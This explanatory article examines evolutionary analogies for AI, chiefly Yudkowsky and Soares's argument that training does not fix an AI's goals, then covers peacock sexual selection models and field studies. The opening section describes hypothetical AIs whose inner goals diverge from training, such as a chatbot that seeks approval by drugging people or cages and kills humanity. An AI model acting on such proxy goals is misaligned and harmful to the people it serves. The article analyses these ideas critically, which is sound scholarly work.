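# The peacock's tail and other evolutionary analogies for AI: what they can and cannot predict

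## The argument from evolution to AI and the terms it uses

Evolutionary analogies for artificial intelligence compare the training of AI models to biological evolution and infer something about the models from what evolution produced. The best-known version is in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build an AI far more capable than people, it will cause human extinction. As one step in that case, they use the comparison with evolution to argue that developers cannot determine what such an AI will want by choosing what to train it for. The chapter and their online *Resources for Chapter 4* are both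 titled "You Don't Get What You Train For".

### The argument in the 2025 book

The chapter begins with two aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, who watch apes on the savannah and try to predict what the apes' descendants will care about. *IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment of the book for readers of the forum LessWrong, retells their disagreement. One alien reasons that because evolution has favoured only survival and reproduction, the descendants will care only about those, and so will eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to produce offspring. The other expects them to have drives that merely went along with reproduction, such as a liking for tasty food. The second alien turns out to be right. Humans eventually learned what evolution had been favouring, but kept using contraception and eating sucralose, a sweetener with no calories.

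According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would have predicted the peacock's tail from the basic rules of natural selection, because it makes the bird easier for predators to see and slower to escape them. (Biologists attribute the tail to mate choice, on some accounts through a runaway process in which the trait and the preference for it drive each other up.) The summary gives two reasons for such surprises. One is chance, as when an animal with an odd trait happens to leave many young. The other is that selection shapes behaviour only indirectly. It favoured prehistoric people who enjoyed the taste of sugar, rather than giving them a desire for calories as such, and their descendants used chemistry to make sweeteners that satisfy the taste without providing nourishment.

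Yudkowsky and Soares then compare AI developers to natural selection. Developers cannot write a wish to be helpful into a model, so they reward outward signs of helpfulness, such as approval from the people who read its answers. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement on the book's website, they point out that the training data fit the goal of getting people to say the model helped just as well as the goal of helping them. A model that pursued approval might get it by drugging people if it had more power over its surroundings than it had in training. Or the model might have picked up a preference for something that is to human welfare what sucralose is to sugar. In the book, they call the preferences of a mature AI "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

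The authors' stories about Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged, show most clearly how strange they expect things to get. Scott Alexander summarizes the stories in his review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the version without complications, the only one in which Mink pursues exactly what its makers trained it for, a superhuman Mink cages people and makes them chat in constant delight. With a minor complication, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and builds those instead. With a modest complication, strings of nonsense text trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation, much as opioids do with human pleasure. With a big complication, it prefers angry partners to happy ones, for no reason that anybody could have given beforehand. Alexander brings up the peacock here.

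Yudkowsky had posed the underlying puzzle in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. He asked why people have any motive besides passing on their genes, when human brains can represent how an action affects reproduction. People with only that motive would seem odd to us. In his example, women past childbearing age would babysit their grandchildren until illness made them a net burden, and then kill themselves.

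### Selection, training and goals

Natural selection is the spread of heritable traits whose bearers leave more surviving offspring. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* uses squirrels as its example. Winter killed many ancestral squirrels before they could mate in spring. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over many generations the species developed an innate compulsion to hoard.

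Selection tends to increase reproductive fitness, which is an organism's expected success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. Because fitness is expected success, luck does not affect it. A squirrel killed by a falling branch was not less fit than its neighbour just because it was unlucky. Relatives count because they share some of the organism's genes. On average, a squirrel's own pup carries half of its genes and a full sister's pup carries a quarter, so rescuing two of the sister's pups does as much for its genes as raising one more of its own.

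The counterpart of fitness in AI is the training criterion, the quantity that training adjusts a model to improve. For a language model learning to predict text, the criterion is usually a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss falls as predictions improve. If the text is "the squirrel buried the nut", a model that gave "nut" a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 on that word, and a model that gave it 50% has a loss of 0.69. In later stages of training, the criterion is often a reward, such as a score for how well people like an answer.

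Gradient descent adjusts the parameters. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, it computes for each batch of text how much better or worse the predictions would have been if each parameter had been a little different, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that helps. A toy model with one parameter *w* and the loss (*w* − 3)² shows how this works. At *w* = 0, the loss is 9 and its slope is −6. Subtracting a tenth of the slope moves *w* to 0.6, where the loss is 5.76. A second step moves *w* to 1.08 and reduces the loss to about 3.69. Training a large language model repeats this process with billions of parameters at once. The loss depends only on the model's outputs, so two settings of the parameters that produce the same outputs get the same loss, even if their internal computations differ.

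That leaves room for an inner goal, meaning what a trained or evolved system pursues, as opposed to the criterion that shaped it. Squirrels hoard because they want to hoard. They have no idea of genes and quite possibly none of winter. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a squirrel could in principle want only to pass on its genes and store nuts as part of a plan, but that would require a brain with concepts like "winter" and "mating", and its ancestors had to survive winters long before any such brain existed. An urge to hide nuts was a simpler mechanism, though a rather poor one. They cite a few studies in which squirrels left 70% or more of what they had hidden unrecovered.

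The gap between an inner goal and the criterion may not show while conditions stay the same. A distribution shift is a change from the conditions of training, or of ancestral life, to those met later. Beavers, for example, plug holes when they hear running water, which works well in a river because leaks there make noise. When experimenters built silent but plainly visible leaks, the beavers ignored them.

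*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes the same thing for an imaginary AI agent in a maze. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors, or it may go just as skilfully to the red objects. An observer could not have predicted which from its training record.

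*Risks from Learned Optimization* also introduced terms that much of the later debate uses. A *base optimiser* is a process that searches among possible systems for ones that score well, as gradient descent searches among settings of a network's parameters. If it finds a system that itself searches, among plans or outputs, for those that score well by an objective of its own, that system is a *mesa-optimiser* (the paper gives *mesa* as Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*). In the paper's biological example, natural selection is the base optimiser and human brains are the mesa-optimisers. The term is narrower than "inner goal" because it requires an actual search inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in without searching for anything, and most organisms, according to the paper, only follow rules of thumb that selection has left them with. The hoarding squirrel may well have an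 inner goal without being a mesa-optimiser.

### How an argument from analogy works

Hubinger and colleagues call evolution "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. As an existence proof, it shows that a search for one thing has, at least once, produced minds that pursue another. Concluding that gradient descent will do the same requires a further inference.

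Philosophers have studied inferences of this kind closely. Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives the general form: a source resembles a target in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and so the target plausibly has that feature or one like it. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might bear life, since they orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis, and in several cases have moons. The philosopher Mary Hesse laid such arguments out in two columns, with likenesses running across and the relations within each domain running down. Here is the argument from evolution in that form:

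| | Natural selection (source) | AI training (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | Differences in reproduction change the genes of a population | Differences in score change the parameters of a model |
| Known likeness | The change depends on what organisms do, whatever their motives | The change depends on what the model puts out, whatever its motives |
| Known difference | Selection acts on a genome of about 750 megabytes, from which a brain then grows | Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the model directly |
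| Feature to project | People pursue goals other than reproductive fitness | Models will pursue goals other than the training criterion |

Counting rows is a poor way to judge the argument, because a likeness can be worthless as evidence. For example, "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody concludes from this that congruent line segments do. Hesse therefore considered how the items within each column are related. She required that the known likenesses be causally related, in the source, to the feature one wants to project onto the target, and that those causes not be known to be missing from the target.

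Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, thinks this too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and guessed that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal, although no known cause linked that property to the rest. Bartha asks instead for a clear relationship in the source, causal or otherwise, that could generalise. This means sorting features into critical and secondary ones. As Kenny Easwaran explains in his review of the book, the argument makes its conclusion plausible if the two domains are known to share at least one critical feature and are not known to differ in any. Differences in secondary features only weaken the argument.

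The question of whether Mars has life shows how to sort relevant similarities and differences from irrelevant ones. Mars is far colder than the Earth, but things live in Antarctic ice, so the cold may not rule out life. Both planets have moons, but if life on Earth began in tide pools, as some conjecture, the size of the Earth's moon mattered, and the Martian moons are too small to have raised tides. These facts hardly change the number of similarities between the planets, but they change our understanding of why the Earth has life.

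The argument from evolution depends largely on why humans ended up with goals other than fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares say that selection favoured whatever mechanism most easily produced useful behaviour at the time, and that crude urges were available long before understanding was. They say that gradient descent works in the same way. If that is the right cause and training shares it, the analogy has its critical feature. If the cause was instead that the genome is too small to hold a detailed specification of a mind, the difference in the table's third row would be critical and might block the inference. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give weight to that difference when the projected feature is kindness. They argue that genes that build real friends were a compact way of getting animals that look like good friends, and that gradient descent has less need of compact solutions because it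 has far more room for detail. They also warn against generic biological analogies and recommend narrow ones, used with care. They can consistently rely on a likeness for one conclusion and deny it for another, but each projection needs its own defence because what counts as critical depends on the feature being projected.

Bartha thinks even a good analogy can show only that a conclusion is plausible and worth investigating, and can do little to confirm it. Darwin claimed about as little for his own analogy between the breeding of domestic animals and natural selection. He wrote that it made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", and that the real support had to come from the facts the hypothesis explained. People who rely on evolution in the AI debate sometimes reply that they have no other example to use. A character in the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* says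 he keeps bringing up human evolution because it is the only known case of an outer search producing an inner general intelligence.

### Three claims under one comparison

People use the comparison to support at least three different claims, which often travel together.

The *unpredictability claim* is that someone who knows the criterion cannot foresee the traits it will produce. The peacock's tail is one example. *And it was surprisingly good* discusses another, from Yudkowsky: aliens who knew that human taste had evolved around fat, sugar and salt would predict a craving for bear fat with honey and salt flakes, not for ice cream. People disagree about how much the claim asserts. In an exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias, one party doubted that knowledge of past selection or training allows no prediction at all, and a commenter replied that Yudkowsky had only ever denied that one could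 predict the details. A record of forecasts made before the outcome, and specific enough to fail, would settle the question. Explanations after the event are too easy to produce to settle it. As Alexander observes, one can always say that people found companies because status once brought mates.

The *divergence claim* is that inner goals diverge from the criterion after a distribution shift. Contraception and sucralose are the standard examples. Soares said in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference in the ancestral environment between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big difference once technology advanced. Testing the claim requires observing the same kind of system before and after the shift, and the system must remain competent. If an agent keeps hitting walls in the blue-door maze, it has lost a skill, and we can infer little about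 its goal from its behaviour.

Divergence from the training criterion and surprise can each occur without the other. Anyone who noticed that all the training doors were red could have predicted trouble with blue ones, so divergence need not be surprising. The peacock's tail, however surprising, may not depart from the criterion if males with splendid tails leave more young than other males.

The *jump claim* is that abilities can increase suddenly. In another parable from the book, which Alexander quotes, gods compete at a board game with the species they have made, and the god of the hominids says he has nearly won. The others see an animal with no armour, claws or poison, and the god of bacteria replies that brains have not been much of an advantage so far. Soares has predicted a comparable leap for AI, which he calls the "sharp left turn". Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence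 for the sharp left turn*, traces the human leap to the point when people could pass on substantial knowledge to their successors. Evaluating the jump claim requires measurements of ability over time, close enough together to tell a jump from a steep climb, and an explanation of what caused the rise, which the peacock and sucralose examples don't provide.

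## How mate choice can produce a costly ornament

A few months after publishing *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin told the American botanist Asa Gray that the sight of a feather in a peacock's tail made him sick (*To Asa Gray 3 April [1860]*). The thought of the eye had once made him "cold all over", but he had got over that, and small details of structure now bothered him more. The eye is complicated but obviously useful, so it could have evolved through a long series of slight improvements. A peacock's feather is also intricate, but it seems only to make the bird's survival harder.

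Darwin's answer, set out at length in *The Descent of Man* (1871), was sexual selection, meaning selection through competition for mates and choice of mates. A stag with bigger antlers wins more fights, and a peacock with a finer train attracts more peahens, so both can leave more young even if they die sooner. *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism* (Lande and Arnold, 1985) also recounts Darwin's observation that closely related species tend to differ most in the ornaments of adult males, while the females and young look much alike.

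That left the question of why peahens prefer such trains. A female who picks a heavily ornamented male will have sons burdened with the same ornament, so her preference seems to work against her. Grether and Hopkins (2024), in *Sexual Selection and Speciation*, write that Darwin seemed unable to explain it, and that several prominent evolutionists, including Alfred Russel Wallace, criticised the idea of female choice. The preference is easier to explain where males offer food, territory or care, but a peacock gives his mate only sperm. For such species, biologists have mostly argued that the preference and the ornament make each other more extreme, that the ornament advertises a male's quality, or that the preference first arose for reasons unrelated to mating.

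### Fisher's runaway process

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher described the process now known as runaway selection. *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection* (Veller, Muralidhar and Haig, 2020) breaks his argument into two steps. First, once enough females prefer long tails, the extra matings a long-tailed male gets outweigh the harm to his survival, so long tails spread. Second, the preference spreads with them, because genes for long tails and genes for the preference tend to end up in the same animals.

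Suppose that a female with genes for liking long tails mates with a male who has genes for growing one. Their sons tend to grow long tails and their daughters tend to like them, but offspring of either sex may carry both sets of genes. When many females choose this way, long-tailed males become more likely than other males to carry the genes for the preference. A female who chooses a long-tailed male therefore helps, on average, to spread the genes for her own preference.

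The two traits now have a genetic covariance, which measures how far offspring inherit them together, so selection on one also shifts the other. No gene has to affect both traits. The genes for each may even lie on different chromosomes, as Mead and Arnold (2004) explain in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*.

Fisher also had to explain how females came to prefer long tails. He suggested that the preference may have been useful at first. If slightly longer tails helped males survive, females who chose them had healthier sons. Once the preference was strong enough, it could make tails evolve well past the length that was best for survival.

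Whether the process starts can depend on small differences in how common the preference is at first. In one simulation by Veller and colleagues, one gene controlled the trait and another controlled the preference. Two copies of the trait gene cut a male's survival by a fifth, and females with two copies of the preference gene were three times as likely to mate with such a male as with a plain one. The trait gene started at a frequency of 5%. The trait spread to the whole population when the preference gene started at 25%, but died out when it started at 15%.

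### Lande's model of the runaway

According to Grether and Hopkins, it took about 50 years for anyone to model Fisher's ideas formally and test them. In the meantime, many biologists thought of ornaments as marks that kept closely related species from interbreeding. In 1981, Russell Lande published the model that changed this. He assumed that many genes, each with a small effect, influence both the ornament and the preference. A trait that depends on many genes can keep growing, whereas a single gene can spread only until every animal has it.

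In the model, males contribute nothing but sperm. Every female who survives to maturity mates, and her choice of male doesn't affect how many young she raises. Selection therefore doesn't act directly on her preference, which can evolve only by chance or as a side effect of selection on the ornament.

The simplest version, which follows from the equations that Lande and Arnold give, needs only a few quantities. Let *z* be the average size of the male ornament, measured from the size that is best for survival, so that the optimum is 0. Survival falls off on either side of the optimum along a bell curve, and *w*² is the width of that curve. A large *w*² means that survival depends only weakly on the ornament. Let *y* be the females' average preference. At *y* = 0 they are indifferent, and at any positive value they prefer larger ornaments without limit. The selection acting on the ornament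 is then

*b* = *y* − *z*/*w*²

The first term is the effect of mate choice, and the second is the opposing effect of survival, which gets stronger as the ornament moves away from its optimum. In each generation, *z* changes by *Gb*/2 and *y* changes by *Bb*/2, where *G* is the ornament's genetic variance (the heritable variation that selection can act on) and *B* is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference. Both changes are halved because only males express the ornament, so selection acts on it in only one parent. The equations are approximations that assume weak selection and constant *G* and *B*.

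Change stops when *b* is zero, which happens whenever *y* = *z*/*w*², so the equilibria form a line. For any size of ornament, however bad for survival, some strength of preference exactly balances it. Selection does not act directly on the preference, so it favors no point on the line over another.

Together, the two equations imply that away from the line, *b* changes each generation by (*B* − *G*/*w*²)/2 times its current value. If *B*/*G* is less than 1/*w*², selection on the ornament fades and the population settles on the line. If it is greater, selection grows as the ornament grows, and the population runs away from the line.

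In an example with *G* = 1 and *w*² = 10, the threshold for *B* is 0.1. The ornament starts at its optimum, *z* = 0, and females have a mild preference for larger ornaments, *y* = 0.5.

| Generation | Ornament *z*, with *B* = 0.05 | Preference *y*, with *B* = 0.05 | Ornament *z*, with *B* = 0.2 | Preference *y*, with *B* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
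| 20 | 4.0 | 0.70 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 7.2 | 0.86 | 52 | 11 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.96 | 653 | 131 |
| Eventually | 10 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

With *B* = 0.05, *b* shrinks by 2.5% a generation, and the population settles at *z* = 10 and *y* = 1. Without covariance, the preference would have stayed at 0.5 and the ornament would have stopped at 5, so the covariance doubles the exaggeration even without a runaway. With *B* = 0.2, *b* grows by 5% a generation. The two cases look almost the same in the first generation, but after 100 generations the ornaments differ by a factor of about 70.

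Even in the population that settles, the ornament greatly reduces male survival. On the model's bell curve, a male at *z* = 10 is about 0.7% as likely to survive as a male at the optimum. The round numbers make this loss much greater than any real population could bear, but the equations allow it because they assume that every surviving female finds a mate, however few males are left.

A real runaway has to end, and it may do so because males become too burdened to survive or because the heritable variation runs out. *Fisher's lost model of runaway sexual selection* (Henshaw and Jones, 2020) corrects the inconsistencies in Fisher's mathematics. In the corrected model, the ornament can grow until selection has used up the genetic variance, grow exponentially, or grow faster than exponentially, depending on the parameter values.

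The covariance between males and females also matters, because most genes act in both sexes. Lande and Arnold (1985) gave females their own version of the ornament, with a different best size for survival. If the genes for the two versions overlap almost completely, the females' version at first grows nearly as fast as the males', even though males don't choose mates by it. When the population settles, the females' version slowly returns to its best size for survival, while the males keep the ornament.

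### What the model predicts

Yudkowsky and Soares use the peacock's tail as an example of a surprise, and Lande's model helps to separate what someone could have predicted about it from what they could not. Given *G*, *B*, *w*² and the starting preference, one can calculate whether the ornament will settle or run away. If it settles, one can also calculate its size, which for an ornament that starts at its optimum is the starting preference divided by (1/*w*² − *B*/*G*).

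But that formula is very sensitive to *B* near the threshold. With *B* = 0.09 instead of 0.05, the ornament settles at 50 instead of 10. If *B* is 0.05 but females start with a mild preference for smaller ornaments, *y* = −0.5, it shrinks to −10. The variable *z* could stand for a tail, a crest or a song. We can use the equations to predict when exaggeration will occur, but we have to specify which trait females have started to prefer.

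(Why showy ornaments are usually enlarged versions of ordinary traits, rather than reduced ones, is a question in its own right. *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection* attributes this to how well larger ornaments work as signals. That predicts the direction of change, though still not the trait.)

Chance also moves populations after they have settled. *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection* (Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues, 2009) simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of 324 combinations of settings, starting both populations in a pair at the same point on the line of equilibria. Random differences in who left offspring moved the populations along the line, and selection did not return them to where they started. Even in populations with an effective size of 1,000, a pair could drift so far apart within a thousand generations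 that females from one would seldom accept males from the other.

Their mathematics applies to the worked example. In the case that settles at *z* = 10, if the preference has a genetic variance of 0.0625, the drift formula gives a standard deviation of about 4.9 in ornament size after 1,000 generations in populations of 1,000. Two populations with the same genetics and the same predators could plausibly end up at 5 and 15.

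How often the conditions for a runaway occur in nature is less certain. Lande's model assumes that each female compares every male in the population. Roff and Fairbairn (2014), in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, collected field studies of 20 species and found that females typically look at only a few males; peahens averaged three. When they simulated mate choice with such limits, the genetic correlation between ornament and preference (the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1) was generally below 0.2. In the worked example, a runaway needs a correlation above 0.4 with the preference variance just given.

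The comparison is rough, because Roff and Fairbairn did not simulate the example's open-ended preferences. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West found in 2000 that such preferences are particularly prone to runaway, so the example is, if anything, a favourable case for it. Roff and Fairbairn concluded that rapid coevolution of ornament and preference is unlikely in natural populations. They thought it most likely in species such as peafowl, whose males gather to display while the females move among them to choose a mate.

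Another objection is that choosing takes time and energy. If choosy females leave fewer young, the line of equilibria can shrink to a single point, sometimes one with no ornament. Some biologists concluded that this ruled out runaway selection. Mead and Arnold disagree, because later models allow runaways even when choosy females leave fewer young. They add that populations that settle at an equilibrium may be the most common case in nature, since settling requires less extreme genetics. In other models, populations neither settle nor run away permanently. Pomiankowski and Iwasa (1998), in *Runaway ornament diversity caused by Fisherian sexual selection*, modeled females with several preferences at once and found that the preferences can evolve in endless cycles if choosing brings too little benefit to offset the loss of young.

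### Handicaps and honest signals

Fisher treats the ornament's burden on the male as a side effect. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that females prefer the ornament because it is a burden. A weaker male would not have survived with a heavy train, so a female who chooses a male that has survived with one gets good genes for her young. Zahavi called such an ornament a handicap.

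Many biologists doubted that this could work, since the sons inherit the handicap along with the good genes. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that persuaded a lot of them. Males in the model differ in quality, which females cannot see directly. The size of an ornament can reveal quality if making it a little bigger harms a weak male more than a strong one.

A toy example, much simpler than Grafen's mathematics, shows how this keeps males honest. Suppose an ornament of size *s* gives a male *s* units of extra mating success but reduces the survival of a male of quality *q* by *s*²/(2*q*). A male of quality 1 does best with an ornament of size 1, for a net gain of 0.5, while a male of quality 2 does best with size 2, for a net gain of 1. If the weaker male grew an ornament of size 2 to pass as the stronger one, he would gain 2 in mating success and lose 2 in survival, for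 no net gain. Females are therefore right to take a larger ornament as a sign of higher quality.

Grafen thought his model vindicated Zahavi. Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó rejected that reading in *The Handicap Principle* (2020), which argues that biologists had turned an erroneous hypothesis into a principle. Zahavi had claimed that signals must be wasteful to be reliable. Penn and Számadó reply that males in Grafen's model waste nothing. Each invests in his ornament as long as doing so increases his fitness, and the trade-off between mating and survival is worse for weak males.

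The toy example supports them on this point. The ornament of size 2 would be just as reliable if it cost the strong male nothing, as long as it still cost the weak male 2. The argument is partly about what the word "handicap" should mean, but it also changes what a biologist has to measure. To show that an ornament is honest, a biologist has to compare what the same ornament would cost males of different quality, because a costly ornament is not necessarily honest.

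On either reading, this kind of account should predict more about the ornament than Fisher's does. Roberts and Petrie (2019), in *Commentary: Mating Preferences of Selfish Sex Chromosomes*, think the interesting question is why sexually selected traits take the particular forms they do. They object to a newer theory, in which genes on the sex chromosomes favour preferences for traits that harm males, because having only one leg would fit it as well as a train does. If ornaments instead advertise good genes, they should at least be hard for a sickly male to produce. That rules out many traits, although a long train, a loud song and a tiring dance would all still qualify.

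### Sensory bias

Females may also have had the preference before the ornament existed. For example, birds whose ancestors ate red berries may respond strongly to red, so females notice a male with red feathers. Biologists call this sensory bias, or sensory exploitation. It explains where a preference comes from without assuming that it benefits the female's young. It may also allow some prediction, because a biologist could test what catches a bird's attention before any male has evolved the ornament.

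Runaway, advertisement and sensory bias can all operate in the same species. Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2022), in *The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality*, simulated them together. In one run, a population of 1,000 animals with 15 possible ornaments evolved for a million generations. Some ornaments carried no information about a male's quality, while others depended on it, either because large ones burdened weak males more or because a small investment was enough to show a male's condition. Having a preference did not itself reduce the number of young a female had, but inspecting more males did.

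Every type of ornament evolved. Strong preferences often arose by chance for ornaments that no male yet had, and these preferences had no effect until a male appeared with one. In further sets of 200 runs, Henshaw and colleagues varied one property at a time and found that ornaments were more likely to become exaggerated if they depended more on quality or stood out more to females.

When all the ornaments were uninformative, females largely stopped searching once the cost of searching passed a low level, but they kept searching at costs a hundred times higher when the ornaments depended on quality. When both kinds were present, the uninformative ornaments could survive alongside the others, because females already comparing males for quality could act on their other preferences at no extra cost.

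So a biologist who knew these settings could have predicted which kinds of ornament would appear most often across many runs. It would have been much harder to predict which of several similar ornaments would take over in a single run, such as the evolution of peafowl, because that depended partly on how preferences had drifted by chance.

### The dispute over arbitrary beauty

Richard Prum, an ornithologist at Yale, thinks biologists have been far too ready to assume that ornaments carry information. In *The Evolution of Beauty* (2017), he argues that most ornaments are just what females happen to like. He calls this idea "Beauty Happens" and bases it on Fisher's process and the models of Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick. He wants it to be the null model, the explanation biologists accept unless they have evidence for something more. In a passage that reappears in *Darwin Versus Wallace*, he points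 out that drift from one stable equilibrium to another can make ornaments much more elaborate, so his case does not depend on the dramatic form of runaway.

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne criticized the book in a 2018 blog post, *A new review (and critique) of Richard Prum's book on sexual selection*. He agrees with Prum that many researchers assume good genes uncritically. But he argues that the runaway model is not a null model, because it makes assumptions of its own, and he objects that Prum treats it as if evidence could neither prove nor disprove it. Prum also recommends his view as a way to separate evolutionary biology from its eugenic past, which Coyne thinks is no reason to believe a scientific theory. Coyne quotes a review in which Gerald Borgia and Gregory Ball, who study bowerbirds, say that Prum fails to make a credible case for runaway selection and that textbooks feature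 the idea prominently despite a lack of supporting evidence.

Coyne is right about the assumptions. Lande's model requires that female preferences differ heritably, that males contribute only sperm, and that females lose nothing by choosing. The last assumption is especially easy to violate. *Sexual selection by the handicap mechanism* (Heywood, 1989) showed that when the line of equilibria is stable, any additional selection on female choice moves the population along the line in a predictable direction. A small advantage in the survival of the young would be enough. Where the population settles on the line is arbitrary only if the preference is neutral, or so nearly neutral that drift outweighs selection.

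Prum could still be right about any particular bird. Coyne acknowledges that Prum may turn out to be right, and says there is evidence for nearly every model of sexual selection but not enough to call any one of them ubiquitous. In a species whose males provide only sperm, researchers can at least check whether the young of preferred males survive better than others, or whether their sons are merely more attractive.

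## What studies of peacocks show, and whether the train counts as a failure

Darwin never tested whether peahens prefer peacocks with finer trains. In *Is the peacock merely beautiful or also honest?*, Gadagkar (2003) writes that Darwin relied on anecdotes from gamekeepers and others, and that almost nobody checked until the 1990s. Since then, biologists have mostly studied feral birds, especially those that roam Whipsnade Park in Bedfordshire, England. Males gather at display grounds called leks, where each raises a fan of more than 200 long feathers. About 150 of these end in an iridescent eyespot.

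### Counting and cutting eyespots

Marion Petrie, Tim Halliday and Carolyn Sanders published the first detailed study in 1991. They watched a lek of ten males and saw 33 matings, 12 of them by one male. According to Gadagkar, differences in eyespot number accounted for more than half of the variation in mating success. Peahens visited about three males on average, and none mated with the first male to court her. On 11 occasions the researchers followed a peahen from her arrival until she mated. On 10 of them she chose the male with the most eyespots among those she had visited.

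If each peahen had picked at random from three males, a result that strong would occur about once in 7,700 tries. But that calculation treats the 11 choices as independent, and one male got more than a third of the matings on this lek. If most of the 11 peahens chose him, the result mainly shows that peahens liked him, perhaps for some reason other than his eyespots.

In *Experimental and natural changes in the peacock's (Pavo cristatus) train*, Petrie and Halliday (1994) altered the trains of some males to separate the train's effect on mating from that of a male's other traits. In the winter of 1989–90 they caught 22 males and cut the 20 outermost eyespots from 11 of them, which left the length of the train unchanged. Only six of the clipped males then held display sites where the researchers could watch them. Those six had averaged 3.8 matings in the 1989 season, and they averaged 2.5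 fewer in 1990. Fifteen males with intact trains averaged 0.4 more than the year before. Petrie and Halliday report a one-tailed P value of 0.035, which is the probability of a difference at least that large in the predicted direction if clipping had no effect. A two-tailed test, which also counts differences in the other direction, gives about 0.07.

The comparison group is a bigger problem. Petrie and Halliday had caught only three of the 15 intact males that winter, and those three averaged 2 fewer matings than the year before, almost as large a drop as the clipped males had. Capture might explain much of the clipped males' decline. They looked for an effect of capture among males caught in earlier winters and found none, but they put the power of that test at only 0.3, so it would probably have missed a real effect. Gadagkar's review makes the experiment sound better controlled than it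 was, because it describes the controls as 11 males caught and handled like the others.

The result has held up better than one would expect from the original numbers. Dakin and Montgomerie (2011), in *Peahens prefer peacocks displaying more eyespots, but rarely*, also removed 20 or more of the outermost eyespots from males, and those males mated less than unaltered ones. None of these studies added eyespots. Petrie and Halliday had wanted to, but found the arrangement of some 230 feathers too complex.

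### Whether the young benefit

If the train advertises good genes, ornate males should have healthier young, not just more attractive sons. In *Improved growth and survival of offspring of peacocks with more elaborate trains*, Petrie (1994) tested this with a breeding experiment. She put eight males from the leks in separate pens and gave each four peahens chosen at random, so that the healthiest females could not all end up with the most ornate males. She incubated the eggs artificially and raised all the chicks in the same conditions. Fathers with larger eyespots tended to have heavier chicks at 84 days, and more of their young were alive after two years.

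This is the best evidence that peahens can learn something useful from the train, but it comes from only eight fathers. It also doesn't show whether the chicks' advantage came from their fathers' genes. In *furious about eyespots*, a 2011 blog post hosted by Carleton University, Roslyn Dakin mentions experiments in which altering a male's eyespots changed how much females invested in their eggs. A peahen might therefore lay better eggs when paired with a splendid male, even if the pairs were assigned at random.

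Other evidence from Whipsnade mostly fits the idea that ornate males are in good condition. When the park culled 17 peacocks to reduce their numbers, Petrie and her colleagues found that those with longer and heavier trains had more fat for their weight. A later study of immune responses had mixed results. Gadagkar reports that males with longer trains had stronger responses but males with larger eyespots had weaker ones, even though eyespot size was the measure associated with better survival of the young in Petrie's experiment.

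### Seven years in Japan

The most serious challenge came from a seven-year study of a feral population in a park in Shizuoka, Japan. In *Peahens do not prefer peacocks with more elaborate trains*, Takahashi, Arita and colleagues (2008) found no preference for males with more eyespots, more symmetrically arranged eyespots, or longer trains. According to Dakin, the population had 70 to 100 birds and the researchers saw a couple of hundred matings, far more than anyone had recorded for the species before. Takahashi's team suggested that the train might be a relic that peahens once used in choosing mates and now mostly ignore.

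Critics replied that the Japanese team had measured the wrong thing. In France, Adeline Loyau and her colleagues had found that preferred males had more eyespots but, unexpectedly, shorter tails. According to Innovations Report's *Behavioural ecologists elucidated how peahens choose their mates, and why*, they proposed that peahens judge how densely the eyespots are packed. Simmons, in a short note on the dispute, says that Loyau and Petrie brought up density again in their reply to the Japanese study and suggested that the study might have included too few males. According to Dakin, they also raised the possibility in that reply that the females were copying one another, and critics suggested that the birds were too inbred to differ much in eyespot number.

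Dakin thinks most of these objections fail. The Japanese population was about as large as those in earlier studies. Copying should usually amplify females' existing preferences, so it would not easily hide them. She had first tried to find a flaw in the Japanese study, because she had just watched clipped males lose matings, but then her own data from unaltered males in California also showed no link between eyespots and matings.

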